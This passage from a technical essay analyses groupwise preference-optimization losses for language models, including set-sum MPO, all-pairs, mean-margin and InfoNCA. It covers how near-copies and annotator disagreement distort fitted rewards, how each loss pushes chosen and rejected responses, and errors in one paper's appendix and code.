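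| Loss | One chosen against one equal rejected response, after copying the chosen one (ideal: 0.5) | Fitted strength ratio (ideal: 2.33) |
|---|---|---|
| Set-sum | 0.667 | 0.78 |
| Clean split | 0.333 | 3.92 |
| One-against-all | 0.5 | 1.77 |
| All-pairs, averaged | 0.5 | 2.33 |
| Mean-margin | 0.5 | 2.33 |

Set-sum gets the order wrong, as the reward model did. The clean split gets the order right but exaggerates the gap, because it counts three near-identical answers as three independent wins. The two losses that average over both sets recover the right ratio.

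How often the order reverses depends on what the pools contain. Xu and colleagues analyse a population in which each person likes one of two kinds of response and is indifferent between responses of the same kind. With Luce's rule and enough data, the less popular kind gets the higher reward whenever the popular kind's share of the picks is smaller than its average share of the responses in mixed pools. In mixed pairs, the popular kind always makes up half the responses, so it gets the higher reward. If the language model writes the popular kind 80% of the time and each pool holds four responses, the popular kind makes up 66% of the responses in mixed pools on average, so it needs more than 66% of the picks. In their simulations, 60% of people preferred the popular kind, and with larger pools both DPO and reward-model training produced models that wrote the less popular kind almost exclusively.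 The reversal is therefore more likely when the language model already writes mostly what people want.

### Copies can distort pairwise training too

If every annotator followed the same Bradley-Terry model, enough pairwise comparisons would recover the right scores, even if some responses were copies of others. When annotators disagree, copies affect the fitted scores even with pairwise comparisons. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove this for the standard way of fitting a reward model. They call two responses approximate clones if they are very similar and every annotator values them nearly equally. A method is robust to clones if adding an approximate clone barely changes the fitted rewards.

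The standard method fails because its scores rank responses by their average win rate against the pool, and copies change that average. Suppose A beats B in 60% of comparisons, A beats C in 70%, and B beats C in 85%. No single set of Bradley-Terry scores fits these figures, but a population with mixed tastes can produce them. If we count a response's comparison with itself as half a win, A's average win rate is 60% and B's is 58.3%, so A ranks first. Adding a copy of C raises A's average to 62.5% and B's to 65%, so B now ranks first, even though A still beats B in 60% of comparisons.

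Procaccia and colleagues' remedy is to weight each response by how distinctive it is. They place all possible responses in a space where similar texts lie close together. A response's weight is the share of that space nearer to it than to any other response in the pool, so a near-copy takes its share mostly from the original. In their illustration, three responses sit at corners of a square and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third changes the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24, and the third and its copy have 0.42 between them. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones.

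They also tested it on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, descriptions that mentioned romance had the highest average reward, but after the researchers added near-copies, descriptions that mentioned art did. The weighted fit gave about the same rewards with and without the near-copies. The researchers constructed this case and do not claim to know how common near-copies are in real data. Their theory also assumes many comparisons for every pair of responses, but in practice a response may appear in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar responses to get around this.

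The same weights would work inside the set-sum formula. If each of the two copies in the earlier example counts for half, the chosen set's strength is 1 again and the probability returns to 0.5. A developer can also remove near-copies before training.

### The size of each set must mean something

When all strengths are equal, set-sum favours the larger set, and copies are an extreme case of this effect. The chosen set's probability of winning starts at 1/8 with one chosen response and seven rejected ones, and at 7/8 with seven chosen and one rejected. These probabilities are right for a judge who picks a response at random from the pool, but wrong as a measure of which set is better, because equally good sets should each have an even chance.

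The chosen and rejected sets often differ greatly in size when a developer splits responses at their average quality score. If one prompt has four responses with scores of 5, 4, 4 and 1, the average is 3.5, so three are chosen and one is rejected. If a second prompt has responses with scores of 5, 2, 2 and 1, the average is 2.5, so one is chosen and three are rejected. Set-sum starts at 0.75 for the first prompt and 0.25 for the second.

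This changes how much each prompt contributes to training. In an appendix, Gupta and colleagues work out the first training step when all scores are equal. In the version without extra weights, the total push on the chosen responses is proportional to the rejected set's share of the pool, so one chosen response against seven rejected ones gets seven times the total push that seven chosen responses get against one. The single chosen response also needs a larger change, since it must become seven times as strong as each rejected response to reach a probability of one half. With $\beta = 0.1$, its probability relative to theirs must grow by a factor of $7^{10}$, about 280 million. For a response of 300 tokens (the word pieces in which a model writes), this requires each token to become only about 7% more likely.

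For mathematics answers, the effect may even be useful, because set-sum gives little weight to prompts that are easy for the model, such as one on which 15 of 16 answers are correct. But this weighting determines which prompts training emphasizes, so the developer should choose it deliberately.

The obvious remedy is to average the strengths in each set instead of adding them:

$$P = \frac{V_+/n_+}{V_+/n_+ + V_-/n_-},$$

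where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of chosen and rejected responses. This starts at one half for any set sizes, and it equals the set-sum probability when the sets are the same size. Averaging does have a cost. The formula no longer describes one pick from the pool, because a response's chance of being the pick would depend on which set the developer later put it in.

Averaging doesn't remove the effect of copies either, unless all the responses in a set are equally strong. In the previous section's example, A and B had strengths of 4 and 1, and C and D had strengths of 2 and 1. The averaged probability is 0.625. Adding a copy of A raises it to 0.667, while adding a copy of B lowers it to 0.571. With sums, either copy would raise the probability, to 0.75 for A and 0.667 for B. Mean-margin, which averages scores, also has no bias towards larger sets, but a copy still shifts the average.

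### All judges must share one scale

Fitting a single set of strengths to all judges also assumes that they differ only by random error. If groups of people have lasting differences in taste, pooling their comparisons can hide those differences completely.

Suppose half the annotators like length and give a short, a medium and a long answer to the same question scores of −2, 0 and 2. The other half like brevity and give them 2, 0 and −2. When annotators compare the medium answer with the long one, the first group prefers the long answer 88% of the time and the second group 12%, so the pooled rate is 50%. The same is true of every other pair. A population with no preferences would produce the same data, however many annotators took part. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses this kind of mirror-image population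 to prove that pairwise choices cannot identify the mix of tastes when each annotator makes one comparison.

Now suppose each annotator picks the best of all three answers. The group that likes length picks the long answer 87% of the time, the medium one 12% and the short one 2%, and the other group does the reverse. Across both groups, the long and short answers get 44% of the picks each and the medium one gets 12%. Annotators with no preferences would pick each answer a third of the time, so the disagreement is visible in three-way choices, though it was not in pairwise ones.

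The example also shows that disagreement between annotators breaks independence of irrelevant alternatives, even though each annotator obeys Luce's rule exactly. The pooled odds between the medium and long answers are even in pairwise comparisons but almost 1 to 4 in the three-way choice. A single-scale model fitted to the three-way choices ranks the medium answer last, although it is usually everyone's second choice.

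Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 result from econometrics to argue that one choice among three per annotator is enough to recover the distribution of tastes. The result assumes unlimited annotators and enough variety in the responses they see. Their version also assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, such as relevance or style. These conditions are strong, and in practice an even split between annotators doesn't always mean they disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) separates lasting differences between people from cases in which annotators had no clear preference but had to pick one response.

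To use the extra information, Chidambaram and colleagues train several language models, one for each type of annotator. Their algorithm, EM-DPO, starts with a guess about the types. It uses how well each type's model predicts an annotator's choices to estimate how likely the annotator is to belong to that type. It then trains every model on all the data, giving more weight to annotators who probably belong to that model's type, and repeats both steps. A further procedure combines the models into one and is meant to limit how much worse off any type is than with its own model. The method requires knowing which annotator made each choice, and it multiplies the compute needed for training by the number of types.

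Pooled pairs don't determine a single scale for the average reward across people either. Suppose two annotators compare the same two responses many times, and the first response wins 70% of the pooled comparisons. If both annotators prefer it 70% of the time, their score differences average 0.85. If one prefers it 99.99% of the time and the other 40.01%, the pooled figure is still 70%, but the average is 4.40. Procaccia and colleagues prove that any method's error can be arbitrarily large, even with only two annotators. *The Sign Estimator* shows that the standard approach can therefore give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO follows a version of the average win rate instead of the average reward, and that a modest amount of information about the annotators improves the result.

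Training on groups does not by itself supply the missing information. When a person marks one of three responses as best, that three-way choice can help reveal types. But in most of the datasets described so far, a single AI judge or reward model scored every response, so the set labels do not record human disagreement, even if the scorer learned from people who disagreed.

### The labels must be random draws from the model

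Fitting a probability model usually means assuming the data came from it, but in groupwise training the sets generally come from a fixed rule. In their on-policy experiments, Gupta and colleagues sample five responses from the model and score them with the reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. They take the top two as chosen and the bottom two as rejected, and discard the middle one. The weighted version of their method puts responses with above-average scores in the chosen set and the rest in the rejected set. For mathematics, a program checks whether each answer is correct.

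None of these rules involves chance once the responses exist. If a human panel prefers one response to another in 80% of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the first is four times as strong. But a reward model that scores the first response higher will do so every time, so the loss keeps falling as the ratio of their strengths grows, and no finite ratio is best. The fitted strengths therefore depend on when training stopped and what else the language model had to learn, and a set-sum probability of 0.9 does not mean that anyone would prefer the chosen set nine times out of ten.

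A second problem is that keeping the top and bottom responses makes the choice of items to compare depend on their strengths. Fang and colleagues note that statistical analysis of these models often assumes it does not. This selection also favours responses that the scorer has misjudged, since unusually high or low scores are partly due to error.

Set-sum is the wrong likelihood for these labels even if the judge is truly random. If the developer always marks two of four responses as chosen, exactly one of six possible splits occurs, so their probabilities should add up to 1. The clean-split probabilities do, but the set-sum probabilities add up to 3 because each response is in the chosen set in three of the six splits.

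A smaller case shows the effect on the fit. A judge ranks A, B and C by the Plackett-Luce model with strengths of 4, 1 and 1, and the developer marks the top two as chosen. A comes last in 1/15 of the rankings, and B and C in 7/15 each. With enough data, the clean split recovers the true ratio of 4 between A and B. The set-sum loss is lowest when A is 13 times as strong as B. The order is right, but the gap is more than three times too large. (A response that came last more than half the time would get a strength of zero.)

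This undermines the DPO derivation's link between human preferences and the best language model, which holds only when choices follow the assumed model. When they don't, being the "true" likelihood is no longer a reason to prefer one loss over another. The set-sum loss can still work as a training signal, because it goes down when the chosen responses gain strength relative to the rejected ones. People routinely train classifiers with a logistic loss on deterministic labels. Ordinary DPO has the same problem when a reward model selects the best and worst responses, so this objection doesn't favour pairs over groups.

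The labelling rule also determines how much the failure of independence matters. When a program checks each mathematics answer separately, a copy of a correct answer is also correct, and no other label changes. Unlike in the experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the copies do not compete for one vote, although they still change the set-sum probability. A threshold at the average score makes each label depend on the other responses. With scores of 5, 3, 2 and 1, the average is 2.75 and the response that scored 3 is chosen. Adding a copy of the best response raises the average to 3.2, so the response that scored 3 is rejected. A fixed threshold for all prompts would prevent this, but if all the responses to a prompt fell on one side of it, there would be nothing to compare.

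## Which responses does each groupwise loss push up or down?

The labels in groupwise training rarely come from the probability model that a loss assumes, so it makes more sense to judge a loss by how its gradient changes the language model. Every loss described so far raises the scores of chosen responses relative to those of rejected ones, but the losses differ greatly in how strongly they push each response within a set.

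### One training step

Gupta and colleagues train with the set-sum loss in five steps for each prompt:

1. The model in training and the reference model each compute the log-probability of every response in the group, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.
2. From these two numbers the program computes the response's DPO score $s$ and its strength $v$.
3. The program adds up the strengths of the chosen responses, $V_+$, and of all the responses, $V = V_+ + V_-$.
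4. The loss is $-\log(V_+/V)$.
5. Backpropagation computes how the loss would change with each of the model's parameters, and the optimizer changes the parameters slightly to lower it.

The optimizer averages the gradients of 128 prompts before each update. The published code subtracts the group's largest score from every score before taking exponentials. This prevents overflow, and it doesn't change the loss because it divides $V_+$ and $V$ by the same number.

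### The gradient of the set-sum loss

Write the loss as $\log V - \log V_+$. Raising a response's score by a tiny amount raises its strength in proportion to the strength itself, so the derivative of $v(i)$ with respect to $s(i)$ is $v(i)$. A rejected response $j$ appears only in the first term, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s(j)} = \frac{v(j)}{V}.$$

A chosen response $i$ appears in both terms:

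$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s(i)} = \frac{v(i)}{V} - \frac{v(i)}{V_+} = -\,\frac{v(i)}{V_+}\cdot\frac{V_-}{V}.$$

The loss's derivative is positive with respect to a rejected response's score and negative with respect to a chosen one's, so training lowers rejected scores and raises chosen ones. We call the size of the derivative the push on a response. The downward push on a rejected response is its share of the total strength. The upward push on a chosen response is its share of the chosen set's strength, multiplied by the rejected set's share of the total.

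In the earlier example, the chosen responses A and B have strengths 4 and 1, and the rejected responses C and D have strengths 2 and 1. The rejected set has 3/8 of the total strength, so the chosen set gets a total upward push of 0.375. A has four fifths of the chosen strength, so it gets 0.30 of that push and B gets 0.075. C gets a downward push of 0.25 and D gets one of 0.125.

These are pushes on scores, and the optimizer can only change parameters. A response's push determines how much weight its text has in the update:

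$$-\nabla_\theta L = \beta\Big[\sum_{i\ \text{chosen}} \text{push}(i)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x) - \sum_{j\ \text{rejected}} \text{push}(j)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)\Big].$$

### The losses compared

Leng and colleagues list the derivatives of set-sum, all-pairs, one-against-all and mean-margin for the chosen responses. Those for the rejected responses follow in the same way. With $n_+$ chosen and $n_-$ rejected responses, and with $G_+$ and $G_-$ for the geometric means of their strengths, the pushes are:

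| Loss | Upward push on chosen $i$ | Downward push on rejected $j$ |
|---|---|---|
| Set-sum | $\frac{v(i)}{V_+}\cdot\frac{V_-}{V}$ | $\frac{v(j)}{V}$ |
| All-pairs | $\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_j\frac{v(j)}{v(i)+v(j)}$ | $\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_i\frac{v(j)}{v(i)+v(j)}$ |
| One-against-all | $\frac{1}{n_+}\cdot\frac{V_-}{v(i)+V_-}$ | $\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_i\frac{v(j)}{v(i)+V_-}$ |
| Mean-margin | $\frac{1}{n_+}\cdot\frac{G_-}{G_++G_-}$ | $\frac{1}{n_-}\cdot\frac{G_-}{G_++G_-}$ |

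The next table gives the numbers for the example. The last row is for the clean split, computed from its exact probability.

| Loss | A (4) up | B (1) up | C (2) down | D (1) down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-sum | 0.300 | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| All-pairs | 0.133 | 0.292 | 0.250 | 0.175 |
| One-against-all | 0.214 | 0.375 | 0.393 | 0.196 |
| Mean-margin | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.207 |
| Clean split | 0.292 | 0.716 | 0.672 | 0.336 |

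The set-sum loss pushes A up four times as hard as B, even though A is already stronger than both rejected responses, C and D, while B is weaker than C and only equal to D. The all-pairs, one-against-all and clean-split losses all push B up harder than A. The mean-margin loss pushes A and B up equally, regardless of their strengths.

The losses differ less in how they treat the rejected responses. All except mean-margin push C, the stronger one, down harder than D. Leng and colleagues describe one-against-all as a smooth form of hard-negative mining, the practice of training mostly on the bad examples that the model rates too highly. Set-sum works the same way. In both losses, the rejected responses appear only through their total strength, so C gets exactly twice the push of D. Set-sum therefore pushes hardest on the difficult rejected responses and the easy chosen ones.

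All-pairs also limits how much one strong rejected response can dominate the downward push. If the strength of C rose to 100, set-sum would push C down by 0.943 and D by only 0.009. All-pairs would push C down by 0.488 and D still by 0.175, because its comparisons of D with A and B do not involve C.

At the start of training, all strengths are 1, so every loss pushes the members of a set equally. With two responses on each side, the initial push on each response is 0.25 for set-sum, all-pairs and mean-margin, and 0.333 for one-against-all.

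However, equal pushes don't keep the scores equal, because the same update changes some responses' probabilities more than others'. Length is one reason. Gupta and colleagues compute the score by summing log-ratios over tokens, so if every token becomes 1% more likely, the score of a 600-token response rises twice as much as that of a 300-token response. Leng and colleagues average over tokens instead, to reduce bias towards long responses. A response's score can also rise more than the others' because the response resembles chosen responses to other prompts.

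### What happens to a chosen response that falls behind

Suppose training raises A's strength to 40 and leaves the others unchanged. The set-sum probability is now 41/44, or 0.93, and the push on B has fallen from 0.075 to 0.0017. The loss is close to zero even though B still ranks below C. All-pairs and one-against-all push B exactly as hard as before, because in these losses the push on a chosen response doesn't depend on the other chosen responses. Mean-margin is in between, and its push on B drops from 0.207 to 0.091.

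The losses also respond differently when the average chosen score is fixed. Changing the strengths of A and B from 4 and 1 to 2 and 2 keeps their average score the same. This change raises the set-sum loss from 0.47 to 0.56, lowers the all-pairs loss from 0.61 to 0.55 and the one-against-all loss from 0.97 to 0.92, and leaves the mean-margin loss at 0.53. So for a fixed average score, the set-sum loss is lower when one chosen response is stronger than the other.

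Suppose training could move each score separately, in small steps proportional to its push. Under set-sum, the strength of B would then never exceed 4/3, however long training continued, while the strength of A would grow without limit. The reciprocal $1/v(i)$ of a chosen response's strength falls at a rate of $\text{push}(i)/v(i) = V_-/(V_+V)$, which is the same for every chosen response. The difference between $1/v(B)$ and $1/v(A)$ therefore stays at its starting value of $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$. As $v(A)$ grows, $1/v(A)$ approaches zero, so $1/v(B)$ approaches 0.75 and $v(B)$ approaches 4/3.

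Under mean-margin, A would always stay four times as strong as B. Under all-pairs and one-against-all, A and B would both grow without limit, and their ratio would approach 1.

The outcome under set-sum depends heavily on the size of the initial lead. If A starts at 1.1 and B at 1, the limit for B is 11 instead of 4/3. Set-sum treats the chosen responses almost equally until their strengths differ noticeably, and how quickly that happens depends on $\beta$. Gupta and colleagues report training with $\beta = 0.01$. At that value, a 300-token response reaches a strength of 4 when its tokens become about 59% more likely on average. Leng and colleagues use values between 2 and 15 in their offline experiments, but they average the log-ratios over tokens. Reaching a strength of 4 then requires tokens to become twice as likely on average at $\beta = 2$, and only about 10% more likely at $\beta =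 15$.

In a real model, the responses' scores also depend on shared parameters, so an update that makes A more likely changes the probability of B too. If both are correct solutions that use the same method, B may rise along with A despite its small push. The limit of 4/3 matters most when the chosen responses have little in common, as with two solutions that use different methods.

Set-sum gives the weaker chosen response, B, little upward push. This is a drawback if B is a sound answer to which the model assigns low probability, because the model would probably learn the most from it. But if B is a bad answer that a reward model overrated, all-pairs and one-against-all put most of their upward push on a labelling error. Set-sum is therefore safer when only some of the chosen responses deserve the label, while the other two losses make better use of reliable labels.

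Mean-margin has a different weakness, because one very weak rejected response can almost satisfy it. If the strength of D falls to 0.0001 and the others stay the same, the mean-margin probability rises to 0.993 and the push on every response falls to 0.0035, although C is still stronger than B. In *Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Barbano, Dufumier and colleagues (2022) warn against a similar condition on summed similarities between images, because one or a few very distant negative examples can satisfy it. A single rejected response can pull the average down much further, because the log-probability of a text has no lower limit, unlike their similarities.

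### Inside or outside the logarithm

Researchers in image recognition tested a similar choice before DPO existed. In contrastive learning, a network turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training moves the embeddings of related pictures closer together and those of unrelated pictures further apart. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla, Teterwak et al., 2020) used class labels to decide which pictures are related. For any one picture, the others in the batch with the same label are its positives, and the rest are its negatives. The similarity between two embeddings, divided by a constant called the temperature, serves as the score.

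With several positives, there are two obvious ways to write the loss. The sum over positives can go inside the logarithm or outside it:

$$L_{\text{in}} = -\log\Big(\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i\ \text{positive}}\frac{v(i)}{V}\Big),\qquad L_{\text{out}} = -\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i\ \text{positive}}\log\frac{v(i)}{V}.$$

The inside form is the set-sum loss plus a constant, $\log n_+$, which does not affect the gradient. The outside form averages the logarithms, so a single positive with a tiny share makes the loss large.

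To compare them, Khosla and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 network on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, then froze it and trained a simple classifier on its embeddings. The classifier's first guess was right for 78.7% of test pictures with the outside form and 67.4% with the inside form. Ordinary classifier training on the same architecture reached 78.2%, so the method slightly outperformed standard training only with the sum outside.

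The gradients of the two losses differ only in how they divide the upward push among the chosen responses. In the example, both losses push C down by 0.25 and D down by 0.125, and both push the chosen set up by a total of 0.375. The inside form gives 0.30 of this to A and 0.075 to B, while the outside form gives all of it to B. In general, the push on a chosen response is a weight minus that response's share of the total strength of all responses. The weight is its share of the chosen set's strength in the inside form and $1/n_+$ in the outside form.

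Khosla and colleagues suspect this explains the result, since equal weights stop the positives that happen to lead from dominating. Barbano and colleagues offer a related explanation: the inside form is satisfied as soon as a single positive is more similar than every negative. Khosla and colleagues also point out that the outside loss is never smaller than the inside loss, which they give as a reason to expect it to work better. That argument is weaker, because a larger loss isn't necessarily better for training.

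The outside form can push a chosen response down. In the example, the push on A is zero because A already has half of the total strength. If A had a strength of 10, its share would be 10/14, and the outside form would push it down by 0.214. *SINCERE* (2023) calls this intra-class repulsion. Each positive also appears in the denominators of the others, so the loss can drive apart pictures of the same class. Zhu and colleagues' approximation to the clean split has the same problem, because its loss for $k$ chosen responses equals $k$ times the outside form minus the constant $\log k!$.

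One-against-all avoids both problems. It keeps the sum outside the logarithm, but compares each chosen response only with the rejected ones, so the loss never pushes a chosen response down. Barbano and colleagues proposed this form for images, but they summed the terms instead of averaging them and included an optional margin that requires a wider gap between positives and negatives.

The ImageNet result is evidence that how a loss divides the upward push can matter a great deal, but the effect is probably smaller for language models. Khosla and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, at which a positive with similarity 0.9 is about 20 times as strong as one with similarity 0.6. A new network also starts with unequal similarities, so the inside form can concentrate on a few positives from the first step. By contrast, DPO-style training starts with all strengths equal, and a small $\beta$ keeps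 them close for longer.

### Do rejected responses disappear?

Gupta and colleagues state in a lemma that the set-sum loss reaches a stationary point (a state in which every push is zero) as the probabilities of all rejected responses approach zero.

No finite set of scores is a stationary point. The push on a rejected response is its share of the total strength, which is always positive, so the loss can approach zero but never reach it. The other losses in the table also have no finite minimum. (InfoNCA, a method that fits the scores to a target distribution instead, does have one, as the next section explains.)

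The lemma's conclusion is correct if training drives the loss to zero, but its proof has a gap. The proof sets the rejected response's share to zero and concludes that its strength must be zero, although a share can also approach zero if the total grows without limit. The total can't do that in a language model, because no response can have a probability above 1, so its strength can't exceed $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{-\beta}$. For example, if the reference model gives a response of 300 tokens a probability of $e^{-300}$, an average of about 37% per token, and $\beta$ is 0.01, the highest possible strength is $e^3$, or about 20. Since $V_+$ has an upper limit, the loss can approach zero only if $V_-$ also approaches zero, and then the probability of every rejected response must approach zero too.

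The same reasoning applies to all-pairs, one-against-all and the clean split, but not to mean-margin. The mean-margin loss can go to zero when the probability of just one rejected response goes to zero, even if the other rejected responses remain likely.

For the loss to approach zero under all-pairs, one-against-all or the clean split, every chosen response must end up far stronger than every rejected one. Under set-sum, only the strongest chosen response has to. For example, if the chosen responses A and B have strengths of 4 and 0.001, and the rejected responses C and D each have a strength of 0.001, the set-sum loss is 0.0005 even though B is no stronger than C or D.

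Training approaches this state slowly. For one chosen and one rejected response, a corollary by Gupta and colleagues gives the chosen score after $t$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ as $\eta t/2$, which grows at a constant rate. The formula repeats the push of the first step, when the scores are equal, but the push shrinks as they separate. If the scores move freely in small steps, the gap $m$ between them satisfies

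$$m + e^m = 1 + 2\eta t.$$

When $\eta t = 10$, the corollary predicts a chosen score of 5, while this equation gives 1.45. By then the push has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.05. After that, each increase of 1 in the gap takes nearly three times as long as the one before, so a fixed amount of training makes the rejected responses less likely, but their probability doesn't reach zero. In a later, more general lemma, Gupta and colleagues acknowledge the restriction to small changes, but they don't mention it in the corollary.

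The appendix also makes two sign errors. It first defines the score as the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, as elsewhere in the paper, but the discussion after the gradient equates the score with *minus* the log-probability. That discussion then assumes training will raise the score when the derivative is positive, though gradient descent lowers it. The two errors cancel, so its conclusion is still correct: rejected responses lose probability and chosen ones gain it. The next lemma reaches the same result with the right definition, and the published code has the correct sign. However, anyone who put only the wrong definition into a training program would teach the model to prefer the rejected responses.

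### Chosen responses can lose probability too

In every row of the example table, the upward and downward pushes have equal totals. For set-sum, 0.300 + 0.075 = 0.250 + 0.125. The totals must be equal because adding the same amount to every score in a group leaves each of these losses unchanged. DPO needs this property to remove the unknown constant $Z(x)$, but the property also means that the loss contains no information about the overall level of the scores.

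Suppose the strengths of A and B fall from 4 and 1 to 0.4 and 0.1, while those of C and D fall from 2 and 1 to 0.02 and 0.01. The set-sum loss improves from 0.47 to 0.06, even though every response has become less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the tenfold fall in the strengths of A and B means their probabilities have fallen by a factor of ten billion.

The lost probability goes to texts outside the group. Suppose the reference model gives a chosen response a probability of 0.2, a rejected one 0.2 and all other texts 0.6, and training changes these to 0.1, 0.001 and 0.899. With $\beta = 1$, the strengths are 0.5 and 0.005, so the chosen response's share is 0.99 and the loss is close to zero. The rejected response's probability has fallen almost to zero, as the lemma requires. But the chosen response is also half as likely as before, and the model mostly writes texts that no one has judged.

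Gupta and colleagues state that minimizing the loss involves raising the probability of chosen responses. They derive this by differentiating the loss with respect to each response's probability separately, as if training could change one without changing the others. In a language model, lowering the probability of a rejected response can also lower the probability of a chosen response that resembles it.

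A case with one pair and only two parameters shows how. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. A small training step changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

$$g_w\cdot g_w - g_w\cdot g_l \qquad\text{and}\qquad g_l\cdot g_w - g_l\cdot g_l.$$

If $g_w = (1,0)$ and $g_l = (2,1)$, the first expression is $1-2=-1$ and the second is $2-5=-3$. Both responses become less likely, but the rejected one's log-probability falls three times as far, so the gap between them widens and the loss goes down. The chosen response becomes less likely whenever $g_w\cdot g_l > g_w\cdot g_w$. This is easiest to imagine for two solutions that differ only in one wrong step.

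With groups, each response feels the pushes on all the others. Under set-sum, the log-probability of B in the example changes in proportion to

$$0.30\,g_B\cdot g_A + 0.075\,g_B\cdot g_B - 0.25\,g_B\cdot g_C - 0.125\,g_B\cdot g_D.$$

The push on B itself is the smallest of the four. B will probably rise with A if it resembles A, but it may well fall if it resembles C more closely. One-against-all would give B's own term a weight of 0.375, which makes B less likely to fall but doesn't rule it out.

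An NLL term on the chosen responses counteracts these falls, because it depends on their actual probabilities and not just on the gaps between scores. Leng and colleagues saw the scores of chosen responses fall substantially without this term under set-sum, all-pairs, one-against-all and mean-margin.

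## What do scores and rankings add to a two-way split?

A judge or reward model usually gives each response a number, and a two-way split keeps only which side of a threshold that number falls on. Suppose four responses have rewards of 9, 7, 4 and 2. A developer who splits at the mean, 5.5, marks the first two as chosen and the last two as rejected. Rewards of 5.7, 5.6, 5.4 and 5.3 would give the same two sets and the same loss. Some methods use the rewards to weight the responses or to set a target for the model, while others use only their order.

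### Weighting responses by their distance from the mean

Weighted MPO (W-MPO) takes each reward's deviation from the mean, adds a multiple of it to the response's score, and then computes the set-sum loss as before. Adding to the score this way is the same as multiplying the response's strength by a weight. Gupta and colleagues argue that unusually good or bad responses are the most informative and so should influence training most.

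However, the paper gives two versions of the method, and they do different things. The main text uses the absolute deviation, so responses with rewards of 9 and 2 both get a large weight. An appendix uses the signed deviation, so the response with a reward of 9 gets a large weight and the one with a reward of 2 gets a small one. With a multiplier of 0.5, the pushes at the start of training are:

| Version | Reward 9, up | Reward 7, up | Reward 4, down | Reward 2, down |
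|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Absolute deviation | 0.366 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.366 |
| Signed deviation | 0.055 | 0.020 | 0.055 | 0.020 |

In the second row, the strengths come from the weights alone because every DPO score is zero at the start. They are $e^{1.75} \approx 5.75$ for the best and worst responses and $e^{0.75} \approx 2.12$ for the other two. The worst response therefore has $5.75/15.74 \approx 0.366$ of the total strength.

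In the signed version, the worst response gets the smallest downward push. A rejected response's push is its share of the total strength, and the signed weight shrinks that share as the response gets worse. This is the opposite of the effect described in the appendix, according to which the signed version more strongly disprefers responses further below the mean.

The problem is clearer with a single pair, where the signed loss becomes $-\log\sigma\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)+0.5\,(r_w-r_l)\big)$ and $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the two rewards. At the start of training, the gradient with respect to the score difference has magnitude 0.029 for a pair with rewards of 9 and 2, and 0.378 for a pair with rewards of 6 and 5. Training would concentrate on the pairs whose order is least certain. In the absolute version, both responses are equally far from their mean reward, so the weights cancel and the loss is ordinary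 DPO.

The code in the paper's last technical appendix takes the absolute value, so Gupta and colleagues probably ran the absolute version. But the code also multiplies the deviation by $\beta$. They recommend dividing the rewards by 10 and report using $\beta = 0.01$, so the multiplier is only 0.001 per point of reward. The starting pushes on the best and second-best responses would then differ by 0.0005, making the weighted loss almost identical to the unweighted one.

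One of the paper's results is hard to reconcile with this code. Shrinking the rewards by a further factor of ten lowered W-MPO's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 20.3% to 14.4%, but it should have brought W-MPO closer to unweighted MPO, which scored about 20.5% with the same base model. The printed function can't run as it stands because it refers to an object it never defines, so the experiments must have used somewhat different code.

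The confusion dates from the first version of the paper, published in December 2024 under the name SWEPO. That version defines the weights with the absolute deviation, then uses the signed deviation in the modified score. It also offers a third option, which uses the deviation itself or its square as the weight, without an exponential. The printed algorithm computes these weights but never uses them, while the theory section multiplies the strengths by them.

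The paper doesn't mention it, but multiplying by the absolute deviation gives the chosen and rejected sets equal total weight, because deviations from a mean sum to zero. The set-sum probability therefore starts at one half however many responses are in each set, which removes the bias towards larger sets. For example, rewards of 5, 4, 4 and 1 have a mean of 3.5, so the three chosen responses have weights of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the rejected one has a weight of 2.5. The probability starts at 0.5 with these weights and at 0.75 without them. The exact position of the threshold also matters less, because a response close to the mean has a weight close to zero whichever set it joins. With exponential weights, such a response still has a weight of about 1.

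All of these weights worsen set-sum's neglect of the weaker chosen responses, because they give the best response a lead from the first step. Under W-MPO, if the scores could move freely as in the previous section, the response with a reward of 7 could never grow to more than about 1.6 times its starting strength. This limit is reasonable if an answer rated 7 is much worse than one rated 9, but wasteful if both are good and take different approaches.

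### Using the rewards as a target

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, drop the two sets altogether. Their method, InfoNCA, turns the rewards into a target share for every response and trains the model's shares to match:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} t_i \log\frac{v(i)}{V}, \qquad t_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}.$$

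Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and the temperature $\alpha$ controls how strongly the target favours the highest rewards.

The target $t_i$ is the probability that response $i$ came from the best possible model, $\pi^*$, when one of the $K$ responses is drawn from $\pi^*$, the others are drawn from the reference model, and all are shuffled. By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to $\pi^*(y_i)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)$, because the product of all $K$ reference probabilities is a common factor and cancels. That ratio is proportional to $e^{r_i/\alpha}$, as in the DPO derivation, so normalizing over the $K$ responses gives $t_i$.

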